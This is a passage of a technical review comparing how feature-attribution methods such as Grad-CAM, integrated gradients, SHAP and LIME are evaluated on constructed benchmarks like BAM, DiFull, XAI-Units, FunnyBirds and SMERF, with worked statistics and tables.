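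Despite its name, MCR is a difference between two shares. Doubling every value in a map doesn't change MCR, but adding a constant does. In the four-pixel example used to introduce MCS, the region's shares are 1.4/1.6 and 0.4/2.0, so the MCR is 0.675. Adding 0.2 to every pixel lowers MCR to 0.464 but leaves MCS at 0.5.

These are the results for two networks. The "wrong order" columns give Li and colleagues' reversed IDR, the share of pairs in which the unhelpful object scores higher than the scene pixels it covers:

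| Method | ResNet-50: MCS | ResNet-50: MCR | ResNet-50: wrong order | VGG16: MCS | VGG16: MCR | VGG16: wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.071 | 0.310 | 0.5% | 0.088 | 0.666 | 0.6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.024 | 0.301 | 20.1% | 0.051 | 0.630 | 2.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.046 | 0.285 | 11.2% | 0.048 | 0.633 | 12.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.205 | 9.0% | 0.320 | 0.693 | 19.6% |
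| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.268 | 0.653 | 20.3% | 0.231 | 0.774 | 28.3% |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM ranks first on MCS but last on MCR. Li and colleagues attribute this to its coarse maps, which extend into the background. On VGG16, where its maps are finer, it ranks second on MCR.

Contrastive excitation backpropagation has the highest MCR on both networks but also puts the most pairs in the wrong order. Its average attribution for objects under the ResNet-50 scene model was only 0.025, so many of these errors may involve values too low for a viewer to notice. The plain gradient puts almost no pairs in the wrong order, as in BAM. Grad-CAM ranks second on IDR with ResNet-50 and fourth with VGG16. Li and colleagues write that it does worse on IDR than in BAM on ResNet-50, but their table shows this on VGG16.

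They also tested these methods, with occlusion and RISE, on ordinary photographs. The pointing game is the share of images in which the map's brightest pixel lies on the object. "Salient area" is the share of bright pixels that lie on the object, counting a pixel as bright if it reaches half the map's maximum. "Class similarity" is the correlation between the maps for the most and least likely classes, which should be low. Instability is max-sensitivity. The values are averages over two datasets and two networks:

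| Method | Pointing game | Salient area | Class similarity | Instability | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.536 | 0.435 | 0.461 | 0.168 | 0.282 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.551 | 0.470 | 0.990 | 0.041 | 0.384 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.557 | 0.458 | 0.516 | 0.116 | 0.286 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.754 | 0.577 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.430 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.709 | 0.582 | 0.226 | 0.021 | 0.397 |
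| Occlusion | 0.512 | 0.389 | −0.099 | 0.014 | 0.308 |
| RISE | 0.750 | 0.217 | −0.239 | 0.002 | 0.434 |

The plain gradient had the fewest ordering errors on eBAM but ranks last on insertion and stability. RISE almost ties for first place in the pointing game and comes last on salient area, although both statistics measure whether a map locates the object. This happens because RISE's maps are often brightest on the object but also have bright patches in the background.

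### Methods that ignore the model

Scoring useless methods shows which combinations of scores are uninformative. In the table below, the colouring program is the segmentation program described earlier, which gives pixels of the named class a score of 1 and all others 0. The faint version gives the other pixels 0.95, except one corner pixel, which it scores 0 so that rescaling leaves the scores unchanged. The figures assume that the pasted object always covers pixels of the scene class.

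| Useless method | MCS | IDR | IIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same non-zero score everywhere | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Fresh random noise | About 0 | About 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Colouring program | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Faint colouring program | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |

The constant map passes only IIR, while the colouring program fails only IIR, which is a good reason to report all three metrics together.

The faint program is harder to dismiss because it does very well on both rates and poorly on MCS, as the plain gradient does in BAM. On eBAM, the plain gradient had an MCS of 0.071 on ResNet-50 and put 99.5% of pairs in the right order. Tests with randomised weights show that the plain gradient depends on the model, but its BAM scores alone don't establish this. Comparing the trained model with a randomised copy would expose the faint program, because its map for a given class would be the same for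 both models.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

Kendall's rank correlation counts pairs. If two rankings put C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, the version that allows for ties, given in *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, is

τ_b = (C − D)/√((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)),

where T₁ and T₂ count the pairs tied only in the first or only in the second ranking. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

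The five methods tested on eBAM form ten pairs. On ResNet-50, MCS and MCR rank five pairs in the same order and five in opposite orders, so τ_b is 0. On VGG16, they rank eight pairs in the same order and two in opposite orders, so τ_b is 0.6. *MCIR* (2026) converts τ_b into a disagreement score, (1 − τ_b)/2, which equals the share of pairs in opposite orders when there are no ties. This score is 0.5 for ResNet-50 and 0.2 for VGG16.

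Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks. For the MCS and MCR rankings, it is −0.10 on ResNet-50 and 0.80 on VGG16. When there are no ties, it depends on the sum of the squared differences in rank, so large changes in rank have more weight. Grad-CAM's fall from first to fifth on ResNet-50 contributes 16 of the 22 points in that sum.

Both statistics can also compare an attribution map with a known order of features. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated three sets of tabular data with 20 features and calculated each feature's true importance from the formula that produced the labels. The proposed method, AGOP-IxG, is gradient times input with a filter, built from the training data's gradients, that suppresses directions in which the model's scores vary little. In the simplest task, five features determine the label. Top-5 precision is the share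 of the true top five that a method finds, and noise mass is the share of attribution on the other 15 features:

| Method | Spearman | Top-5 precision | Noise mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.895 | 0.066 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.915 | 0.172 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.801 | 0.160 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.685 | 0.245 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.643 | 0.299 |

LIME leads on precision and AGOP-IxG on the other two measures. Only the difference in noise mass is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

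A Spearman correlation of 0.707 is close to the highest value most methods could reach on this task. The 15 irrelevant features tie at zero in the true ranking, but most methods give them slightly different scores. Even a method that ordered the five relevant features perfectly would reach only 0.76 if it gave the others tiny, distinct scores. In Katakam's other two tasks, each class score depends on two to four features, which lowers this ceiling to between 0.52 and 0.70. Comparing Spearman correlations across tasks can therefore mislead. Noise mass, by contrast, hardly changes with the order of tiny scores.

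Statistics that use only ranks can also disagree with those that use amounts. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, offers both kinds for time series in which the designer has planted a feature at a known time. AUC-ROC is the chance that a random time step inside the planted window scores higher than one outside it, relevance rank accuracy is the share of the top-ranked steps that lie inside, and relevance mass accuracy is the share of total attribution inside. Suppose the first two of five steps contain the feature:

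| Attribution map | AUC-ROC | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 1.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The first map has a perfect order but puts half its attribution in the wrong place, so which map is better depends on whether the user relies on the order or the brightness.

Some attribution methods only rank features. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) notes that its Ra-NEM method's values do not represent the size of each feature's effect, so it evaluates the method with metrics that test order. BAM's region averages would be hard to interpret for such a method. If two pixels score 0.9 and 0.1 in one image, and 0.6 and 0.6 in another, the second image has the higher region average, 0.6 against 0.5. Squaring every score keeps the order of the pixels but gives the first image the higher average, 0.41 against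 0.36. IDR can therefore change when a method expresses the same pixel order with different values.

### Uncertainty from images and from models

Ranking methods reliably takes a large test set when their scores are close. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of models for tables that contain text, derives the expected Kendall correlation between rankings from two independent benchmarks of the same size. This correlation approaches 1 as the benchmarks grow, at a rate that depends on the smallest gap between any two competitors. For example, suppose one attribution method orders 80% of image pairs correctly and another 82%. If each is tested on its own random sample of 100 pairs, the worse method will score higher about a third of the time. With 10,000 pairs each, this will happen less than once in a thousand tests.

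More images don't help with uncertainty about the models. Yang and Kim's standard deviations for IDR and IIR come from ten trials with different images and the same trained network. If the gap between two models varies between retrained pairs with a standard deviation of σ_m, and between images with a standard deviation of σ_x, the standard error of the mean gap is

√(σ_m²/M + σ_x²/(Mn)),

where M is the number of retrained pairs and n is the number of images for each. With σ_m = 0.05 and σ_x = 0.20, a single pair of models tested on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.050. Five pairs tested on only 400 images each have a standard error of 0.023.

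Katakam repeated the procedure with four random seeds, generating new data and training a new model each time. In the simplest task, the Spearman correlations for AGOP-IxG and LIME differed by 0.011, less than their standard deviations across seeds (0.027 for AGOP-IxG and 0.041 for LIME). Since both methods explained the same four models, the spread in the difference between their correlations across seeds would be more informative than the separate standard deviations.

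*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the ranking of features within one explanation. It treats each feature's score as a distribution and tests whether the distributions of different features are far enough apart to order the features reliably. Its k-stability measure is the longest run of top-ranked features whose order is reliable. Features below that point are better treated as tied.

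### Changing the test settings

How attribution methods rank in a deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 images and found that the ranking changed considerably with the replacement.

They prove that this can happen even with a linear model. If the tester replaces pixels with zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are optimal. If the tester adds uniform noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal. In the four-pixel model at the start, setting a pixel to zero changes the score by its weight times its brightness, so pixel 4 matters most and the gradient-times-input map is correct. The expected effect of adding noise is proportional to the weight alone, so pixel 1 matters most and the plain gradient map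 is correct.

Insertion rankings were more stable, but this isn't necessarily a good sign. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the methods' insertion score came from images unlike the training data. MCS and IDR compare attributions directly, so they don't require choosing a replacement, although that choice still affects how Yang and Kim checked the models.

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* measured how well rankings of eight methods agreed across settings, counting a Spearman correlation above 0.8 as strong. Correlations were strong in only 2 of 18 comparisons between network architectures, 5 of 18 between datasets, and none of the nine between deleting the most important pixels first and deleting the least important first. None were strong in the four cases tested with ROAD, the deletion test designed to make such results more consistent. Rankings did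 stay similar at different stages of training one network, but those stages share most of their learning, so this doesn't show whether rankings would stay similar if the network were retrained from scratch.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The choice of statistic mattered too. Grad-CAM and a related method located objects best on convolutional networks and most transformers when a rectangle around the object counted as correct. Using the object's exact outline instead showed that much of this advantage came from the rectangle being too easy a target.

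Similar changes occur in tests of which parts of a supplied text a language model used for its answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports how methods score when the parts they rank highest are removed. On one dataset, TracLLM scored 14.31 and ContextCite scored 34.07 when the test removed one part, but both scored 54.02 when it removed five.

*Position* (2026) cites a much larger comparison, LATEC, which evaluated 17 methods with 20 metrics in 7,560 combinations and found that conflicting metrics made the rankings unreliable. One response is to combine the rankings. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* does this by counting how often each method beats each of the others over 26 cases and converting the win rates into a single score. This reduces the influence of any one setting, but a method's overall rank depends on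 which settings the designer included. Someone choosing a method for a particular network would learn more from the results for similar networks than from the combined score.

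## Whether a trained model uses the features its designer planted

Every comparison between attribution maps assumes that the tester knows what the model relies on. Perfect accuracy doesn't show that a trained model uses a feature its designer planted in the training data, because several features may predict the label and the model can classify every image correctly using only some of them. Many models can be equally accurate while using different information, which researchers call the Rashomon effect, following the statistician Leo Breiman.

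### Full accuracy from half of the planted features

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top-left edge. The other had a round object in the centre and another at the lower-right edge. The network classified both images correctly. A designer would mark both objects in each image as the ground truth, but when Zhang and colleagues showed the network the central and edge objects separately, its accuracy was 100% on the edge objects and 50%, chance level, on the central ones.

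They conclude that the network completely ignored the central objects. The test does show that the edge objects were enough and the central ones weren't, but a network can produce these results and still use the central object. Suppose each object supplies evidence of 1 if it is a rectangle, −1 if it is round and 0 if it is missing. A network computes 3 × edge + centre + 2 and answers "rectangle" if the result is positive:

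| Objects shown | Score for rectangles | Score for round objects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | −2 | 100% |
| Edge only | 5 | −1 | 100% |
| Centre only | 3 | 1 | 50% |

The central object changes the score in every image that contains it, so a correct map would give it some attribution.

A model may also use features its designer expected it to ignore. In a 2020 benchmark by Adebayo and colleagues, the background perfectly predicted whether an image showed a dog or a bird. The model did well on backgrounds alone, so they expected a correct attribution map to highlight only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on the same data and found that it also did well on the animals alone, so a model may use the animal even when the background is enough to classify the image.

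### Suppressor variables

A model may even need a feature that is unrelated to the label. Suppose a designer brightens a patch in some images and darkens it in others, and the label y records which (1 or −1). The patch's brightness, x₁, also depends on the lighting, n, which is equally likely to be bright (1) or dim (−1). The rest of the image shows only the lighting, so x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n:

| Label y | Lighting n | Patch x₁ | Surroundings x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
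|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The surroundings alone predict the label 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The patch alone reaches 75%, because a brightness of 0 could mean either label. Only a model that uses both can be right every time.

The surroundings are a suppressor variable, a feature that helps a model remove noise from another feature. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) also gives background lighting as an example. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains suppressors through colliders, which are variables with two separate causes. Here the patch's brightness is a collider because both the label and the lighting affect it. The label and the lighting are independent, but they become related once we know the patch's brightness. If that brightness is 0, bright lighting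 means the designer darkened the patch.

Attribution methods can attribute a model's entire output to a suppressor. Suppose the model is x₁ − x₂, where x₂ is the suppressor. For x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model outputs −1, and gradient times input assigns 0 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. According to *cc-Shapley*, Stefan Haufe and colleagues observed in 2014 that even the weights of linear models highlight suppressors. Later work by Haufe, Rick Wilming and others found the same tendency in popular attribution methods.

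*Feature salience* (2026) argues that this makes attribution much less useful for diagnosing models, making scientific discoveries and advising people how to change an outcome. In the example, someone who tried to change the label by changing the lighting would fail. The paper also warns that a highlighted watermark may be a nuisance to the model rather than a shortcut, and that attributions alone can't distinguish the two.

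Whether attributing importance to the suppressor is an error depends on which ground truth the tester wants. The lighting doesn't determine the label, but it does determine the model's prediction, so a faithful map has to include it. A benchmark that counts only the patch as correct would reject this correct map.

Designers can avoid the problem by making the foreground and background independent, but *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* criticises benchmarks for leaving out such realistic correlations. BAM leaves out the correlation between foreground and background lighting, because its dogs and bedrooms come from different photographs.

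### Four ways to establish what a model uses

Researchers have tried to close the gap between the planted features and the model's behaviour by controlling different parts of the experiment:

| Approach | What it establishes | Order or exact values? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassign the labels | An accurate model uses the planted feature | An order, and nearly all the credit in the strictest version | Training on an artificial task |
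| Disconnect parts of the network | Some regions cannot affect an output | Exact zeros for those regions | No answer for the connected region |
| Set the weights by hand | How the network computes every output | Exact values, given a rule for removing features | The network may be unlike a trained one |
| Remove parts with a renderer | How much each removal changes the output | Exact values for those removals | Building the renderer and training on incomplete objects |

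### Reassigning the labels

Zhou and colleagues start with natural images and weaken the correlation between their existing features and their labels. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original features then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). They then plant a feature according to the new labels, such as a watermark on every positive image. A model whose expected accuracy exceeds this limit must be using the planted feature.

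At r = 0.5, the limit is 50%. A model could exceed it by luck on a small test set, but the chance of guessing at least 95% of 200 labels correctly is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

A model can also use the absence of a feature. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a model can recognise a negative image by the lack of a watermark at the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution to either location as correct. They criticise Yang and Kim for considering only the region changed for the class being explained.

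They trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, with r = 0.5 and one of five planted changes: a watermark, noise, blurring, or a shift in brightness or hue. Test accuracy exceeded 95% in 70% of the runs. In those runs, they expected nearly all the attribution to fall in the planted region. SHAP came closest, but it put an average of only 69% there when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a uniform map.

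Some of the attribution outside the changed region may be correct. Zhou and colleagues assume that all the evidence of a change lies inside that region, but a network can detect a brighter patch by comparing it with its surroundings, as in the suppressor example. The same could apply to changes in hue and blurring. A watermark is a better test because a network can recognise it without using the rest of the image. SHAP found watermarks more easily when they were more visible, but people most need help finding the ones they would otherwise miss.

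Zhou and colleagues ran a cleaner test on text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The network reached over 97% accuracy. Some researchers treat attention weights as attributions, but the articles received only 8.6% of the total attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Suppressors can't explain this, because each article reveals the label by itself. But because any one article is enough to predict the label, the design doesn't establish how credit should be divided among them.

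For r above 0.5, Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the credit for accuracy between the planted feature and the original image. They calculate that if the model is perfectly accurate, the planted feature's share should be at least 1.5 − r, which is 80% at r = 0.7 and 50% at r = 1. This formula assumes the model would be just as accurate with only the planted feature. But at r = 1 a model could ignore the watermark and recognise the species instead, so the watermark's true share could be zero.

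The guarantee is stronger when r is below 1. At r = 0.7, the watermark and the species indicate different labels in 30% of images, and a perfectly accurate model must always follow the watermark. The species can still affect the model's confidence, so the exact share of attribution is still unknown.

### Disconnecting parts of the network

Label reassignment can prove that a model uses one feature, but not that it completely ignores another. The model's architecture can guarantee that it ignores a feature. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) used grids of four ImageNet photographs, each of which the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. In an ordinary grid test, the network processes the whole grid, and the attribution map for a class is expected to highlight that class's photograph. But if two photographs show different breeds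 of dog, features of one may raise the score for the other's breed, so highlighting both could be correct.

The DiFull test removes this possibility by passing each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and giving each its own classification head, the part of the network that produces the class scores. The bottom-right photograph then can't affect the top-left scores, so its correct attribution for them is exactly zero.

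Rao and colleagues put photographs of the same class in both of these positions to detect methods that highlight anything resembling the class. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs because it averages each gradient over the whole grid. If the gradient is 1 throughout the top-left photograph and 0 in the other three, Grad-CAM uses a weight of 0.25 everywhere. Layer-CAM, a related method that doesn't average the gradients, avoided this error.

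This failure may not matter much for the networks people usually use Grad-CAM on. A standard ResNet averages its last activation grid before a linear layer, so the gradient is the same at every position and averaging it loses no information. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull is artificial. They found similar results with DiPart, a less restrictive version in which photographs can influence each other near their borders.

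Methods based on backpropagation, including guided backpropagation, scored almost perfectly on DiFull because no gradient reaches a disconnected photograph. When applied to the input pixels on ordinary grids, they highlighted the wrong photographs almost as often as the right one. Passing DiFull is therefore weak evidence that a method can divide credit among regions that all have some influence.

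DiFull provides a reliable version of BAM's comparison between models and needs no retraining. If we treat two classification heads as two models, a photograph can influence only the one connected to it. However, Rao and colleagues note that they can't judge the attribution inside the connected photograph.

### Setting the weights by hand

To know what happens inside the connected region, Zhang and colleagues designed a network's weights themselves. Their main network finds the most common colour among several patches on a plain background. It checks whether each pixel matches one of the chosen colours, then counts the matches. To recognise a whole number N, it uses

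I₍>ᵢ₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)),

which is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise, and

I_N(x) = ReLU(I₍>N−1₎(x) − I₍>N₎(x)),

which is 1 only when x = N. Three such detectors, for red, green and blue, identify a colour. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many parameters as a small ResNet.

Pixels of the colour being explained count towards that colour, pixels of the other chosen colours count against it, and background pixels have no effect. Zhang and colleagues scored each method by how much of its attribution fell on the right pixels and how much of the true importance it recovered. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the background's dark grey. LIME passed or failed depending on which program segmented the image. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

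They also checked the deletion and insertion tests against the true ranking of attribution methods, which was known. They then made the network respond unpredictably to colours outside the design, much as a trained network may respond to unfamiliar images. The Spearman correlation between the insertion test's ranking and the true ranking fell from 0.42 to 0.02. For the deletion test, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

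Even here, the exact values depend on which output the tester explains. Zhang and colleagues treat every coloured pixel as equally important, which is true for the counts but not for the class probabilities. Suppose an image has three red pixels, two green and one blue, and the network applies a softmax to these counts. The probability of red is 67%. Removing a green pixel raises it to 79%, but removing the blue one raises it only to 71%.

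The hand-built detectors also have no defined gradient at the values they are meant to recognise. The detector for 5, for example, outputs 0 at 4, 1 at 5 and 0 at 6, with a sharp peak at 5. A method that uses the gradient there depends on the software's convention, so it could do badly on this network for a reason that rarely arises in trained ones.

### Small models with known behaviour

In *XAI-Units*, Lee and colleagues take a more modular approach, with small hand-built models that each isolate one behaviour. In one, a second feature can cancel the effect of the first. In another, a yes-or-no feature changes the weight of a number, as when salary matters more to a credit score for older clients. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data. These are the mean squared errors for five methods, where lower is better:

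| Method | Cancelling: hand-built | Cancelling: trained | Interacting: hand-built | Interacting: trained | Logical OR: hand-built | Logical OR: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 | 3.287 | 0.066 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
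| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.352 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.064 | 0.063 |

All five were exact on a hand-built weighted sum, so the errors come from more complicated behaviour or from how Lee and colleagues define the right answer. Suppose the weight on x is 3 when c = 1 and 1 when c = 0. At x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 6. The credit depends on which feature the tester sets to zero first:

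| Rule | Credit for x | Credit for c |
|---|---|---|
| Remove x, then c | 6 | 0 |
| Remove c, then x | 2 | 4 |
| Average of both orders (Shapley values) | 4 | 2 |

Lee and colleagues remove x first for interacting features, so even exact Shapley values would count as wrong. For cancelling features, they remove the cancelling feature first. Both choices are reasonable, but in these cases the choice determines even which feature ranks higher.

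A comparison between models depends less on the choice of rule. If a second model always gives x a weight of 1, then c has no effect and gets zero credit under every rule. In the original model, c gets 0, 4 or 2, depending on the rule. So c matters at least as much to the original model as to the second, whichever of these rules we use.

The errors for cancelling features also depend on how the network is built. Integrated gradients did much worse on the hand-built model than on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that the hand-built model's gradients fall to zero when features cancel, while a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons. Since integrated gradients depends only on the function a network computes, the hand-built and trained networks must also compute different functions. They could easily differ when the cancelling feature is between 0 and 1, because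 the data contains no such values.

Known weights are most useful for finding definite mistakes. In one hand-built model, some features add the same amount to every class score, so they can't change the probabilities. DeepLIFT should give these features zero attribution, but the version in the Captum library had an error of 62.9 with default settings. The error fell to zero when Lee and colleagues explained the class scores rather than the probabilities and applied the normalisation that DeepLIFT's designers recommend.

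For images, Lee and colleagues use trained networks, which aren't guaranteed to use the planted features. With balanced backgrounds, three attribution methods put about 95% of attribution on or just around the shape for a convolutional network, but 68% to 71% for a vision transformer. Either the transformer used the background or the methods explained it badly, and the benchmark can't distinguish between the two.

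### Removing parts with a renderer

*FunnyBirds* (2023) lets researchers measure the importance of features in a trained network. Its dataset contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species. Each complete bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the renderer can leave out any of these parts. A part's importance is the change in the model's output when that part is left out, so the designer doesn't have to assume that the network learned to use wings, for example. If it didn't, the importance of wings is zero.

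Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to three other kinds of data. For black-and-white images, they turned the birds into silhouettes and dropped three species that differed from others only in colour. For time series, they followed each silhouette's outline and recorded up to 1,251 distances from a central point. For tabular data, they trained a network on a formula with three features and lowered each feature by 1% of its range, which favours the plain gradient.

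They tested nine methods, though not all on every kind of data. These are the similarity scores, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
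| T-SHAP, regions | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

T-SHAP estimates Shapley values for stretches of a time series, and LORE derives explanations from rules. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP may score near zero on time series because it treats every time step as a separate feature.

The differences on silhouettes are harder to interpret. For the methods that scored 0.378 to 0.380, the standard deviation across images was about 0.43. The ground truth also gives every pixel in a part the same importance. If a network recognises a wing by its tip, a map that highlights only the tip will score badly even though it is more precise than the ground truth.

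The time-series model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was only 0.63. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this doesn't invalidate the test, because it measures what the model does, not what it should have learned. This is an advantage over label reassignment, which proves nothing about a model that fails to learn the planted feature.

### What removing one part at a time misses

Single removals give misleading totals when parts duplicate each other or work together. Consider three models of a species with a distinctive beak and tail. Each model's output is 1 when both parts are present and 0 when neither is:

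| How the model uses the parts | Fall without beak | Fall without tail | Fall without both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Both parts are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Each adds half | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |

In the first model, removing either part alone makes both seem unimportant, although removing both destroys the prediction. Zhou and colleagues use a logical OR to make the same criticism of deletion tests. In the second model, the effects of removing each part alone add up to twice the output. Shapley values divide the credit sensibly in all three models but can't distinguish them.

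Duplication is probably common in *FunnyBirds*, because species that differ in several parts remain recognisable when one is missing. Testing every combination of the five parts would require only 32 versions of each bird, or 16,000 images for the whole test set. This would show which parts can replace each other and which work only together. Such a complete test is possible because the renderer controls a few large parts, whereas individual pixels have too many combinations to test.

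Hand-built models allow a different solution. For a logical OR with two true inputs, Lee and colleagues change both inputs and divide the effect equally between them. They can do this because they know in advance that either input is enough to make the output true.

### Where BAM's accuracy check fits

BAM's check removes a feature from a whole set of test images and measures the change in accuracy. The evidence that the object model uses the objects is as strong as with label reassignment, because the model could not have reached its high accuracy on the composites from the scenes alone. The evidence that the scene model ignores the objects is weaker than DiFull's guarantee, because the pasted objects can still affect its output.

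Judging from the data alone, the case that a model uses its planted feature is weakest for the ten models trained with different numbers of dog scenes. Zhou and colleagues correctly object that the dataset doesn't force these models to use the dog, since a model can always identify a scene from its background, even if a pasted object also predicts the label. But Yang and Kim's tests of the trained models show that six of the ten clearly used it.

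The other four show that accuracy over many images can hide a feature's effect. At k = 0.8, accuracy was 93% both with and without the dog. The dog may have had no effect, or removing it may have corrected the model's labels for five images and made its labels for five others wrong. Removing it could also have changed the model's confidence on every image without changing any label. Recording the class score for each image, as suggested for IDR, would distinguish these cases.

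## Whether results on constructed data carry over to ordinary models and data

People choose an attribution method to explain networks trained on ordinary data, without planted features. Yang and Kim accept that a method that does well on BAM may still give wrong attributions for real images. But they argue that BAM is an easier test, so a method that fails it is also likely to fail harder ones.

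### Failing an easy test and passing one

This argument supports using BAM to reject methods, but not to approve them. Suppose we somehow knew how 20 methods perform on both BAM and ordinary photographs:

| | Correct on photographs | Wrong on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the easy test | 3 | 9 |
| Fail the easy test | 0 | 8 |

All eight methods that fail the easy test also fail on photographs, as Yang and Kim would expect. But only 3 of the 12 that pass are correct on photographs. That is 25%, compared with 15% of all 20 methods, so passing the test is a poor basis for trusting a method's maps.

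The inference that a method which fails an easy constructed test will also fail on photographs assumes that photographs contain every difficulty in the test. BAM's composites have some difficulties of their own, such as the sharp outline of a pasted dog, which few dogs in photographs have. A method that went wrong only at cut-out edges would fail BAM and still explain ordinary photographs correctly. The optimised patches for IIR could cause a similar problem, because their textures don't occur in photographs.

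A tester could check whether the edges created by pasting cause a method's failure on BAM by pasting a patch of bamboo from one photograph into a photograph of another bamboo forest. This adds the edges without adding an object. If the method highlights the bamboo patch as strongly as the pasted dog, its failure probably comes from the pasting.

An attribution method that fails an easy test sometimes passes a harder one. In Yona and Greenfeld's experiments, guided backpropagation produced visibly different maps for trained and random networks when the images contained two objects instead of one.

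### Simple and complex reasoning

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) tested whether methods that succeed on simple tasks also succeed on complex ones. They call a model's reasoning simple if it relies on one region of the image and complex if it relies on several. They point out that BAM covers only simple reasoning.

Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black images of 64 × 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 × 10 pixels and a small box of 4 × 4. The letter represents the object a model should recognise, such as a baseball bat, and the boxes represent false cues, such as a glove and a player. Two of the seven labelling rules are simple and five are complex. These are four of them:

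| Reasoning | Rule |
|---|---|
| Simple, false cue | 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 |
| Simple, true feature | 0 for A, 1 for B |
| Complex, false cues | 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 |
| Complex, conditional | With the large box: 1 if the small box is present, otherwise 0. Without it: 0 for A, 1 for B |

Kim and colleagues trained a network on each rule and tested it on every combination of objects for which the rule defines a label. Accuracy was at least 90% for each combination and usually close to 100%. Some combinations differ by only one object, so this accuracy is good evidence that the networks followed the rules. They counted an attribution method as successful if more than half of the total attribution in its map fell on the relevant objects.

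With simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, except the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and its predecessor DeConvNet. Scores fell when the image contained more irrelevant objects, even when the rule stayed the same.

With complex rules, the average score fell for every method. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) stayed just above half, while Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP fell further. Only one method succeeded on every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects, and it did so for only one of the five complex rules. This was a version of LRP, on the rule that requires both boxes. Integrated gradients highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a user couldn't have told from its maps which rule a network followed.

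The networks for complex rules were also larger, because smaller ones couldn't learn the rules. The difference in size might have caused some of the fall, but Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with two standard networks, AlexNet and VGG16. Success on simple reasoning therefore didn't reliably predict success on complex reasoning, even with the same three objects.

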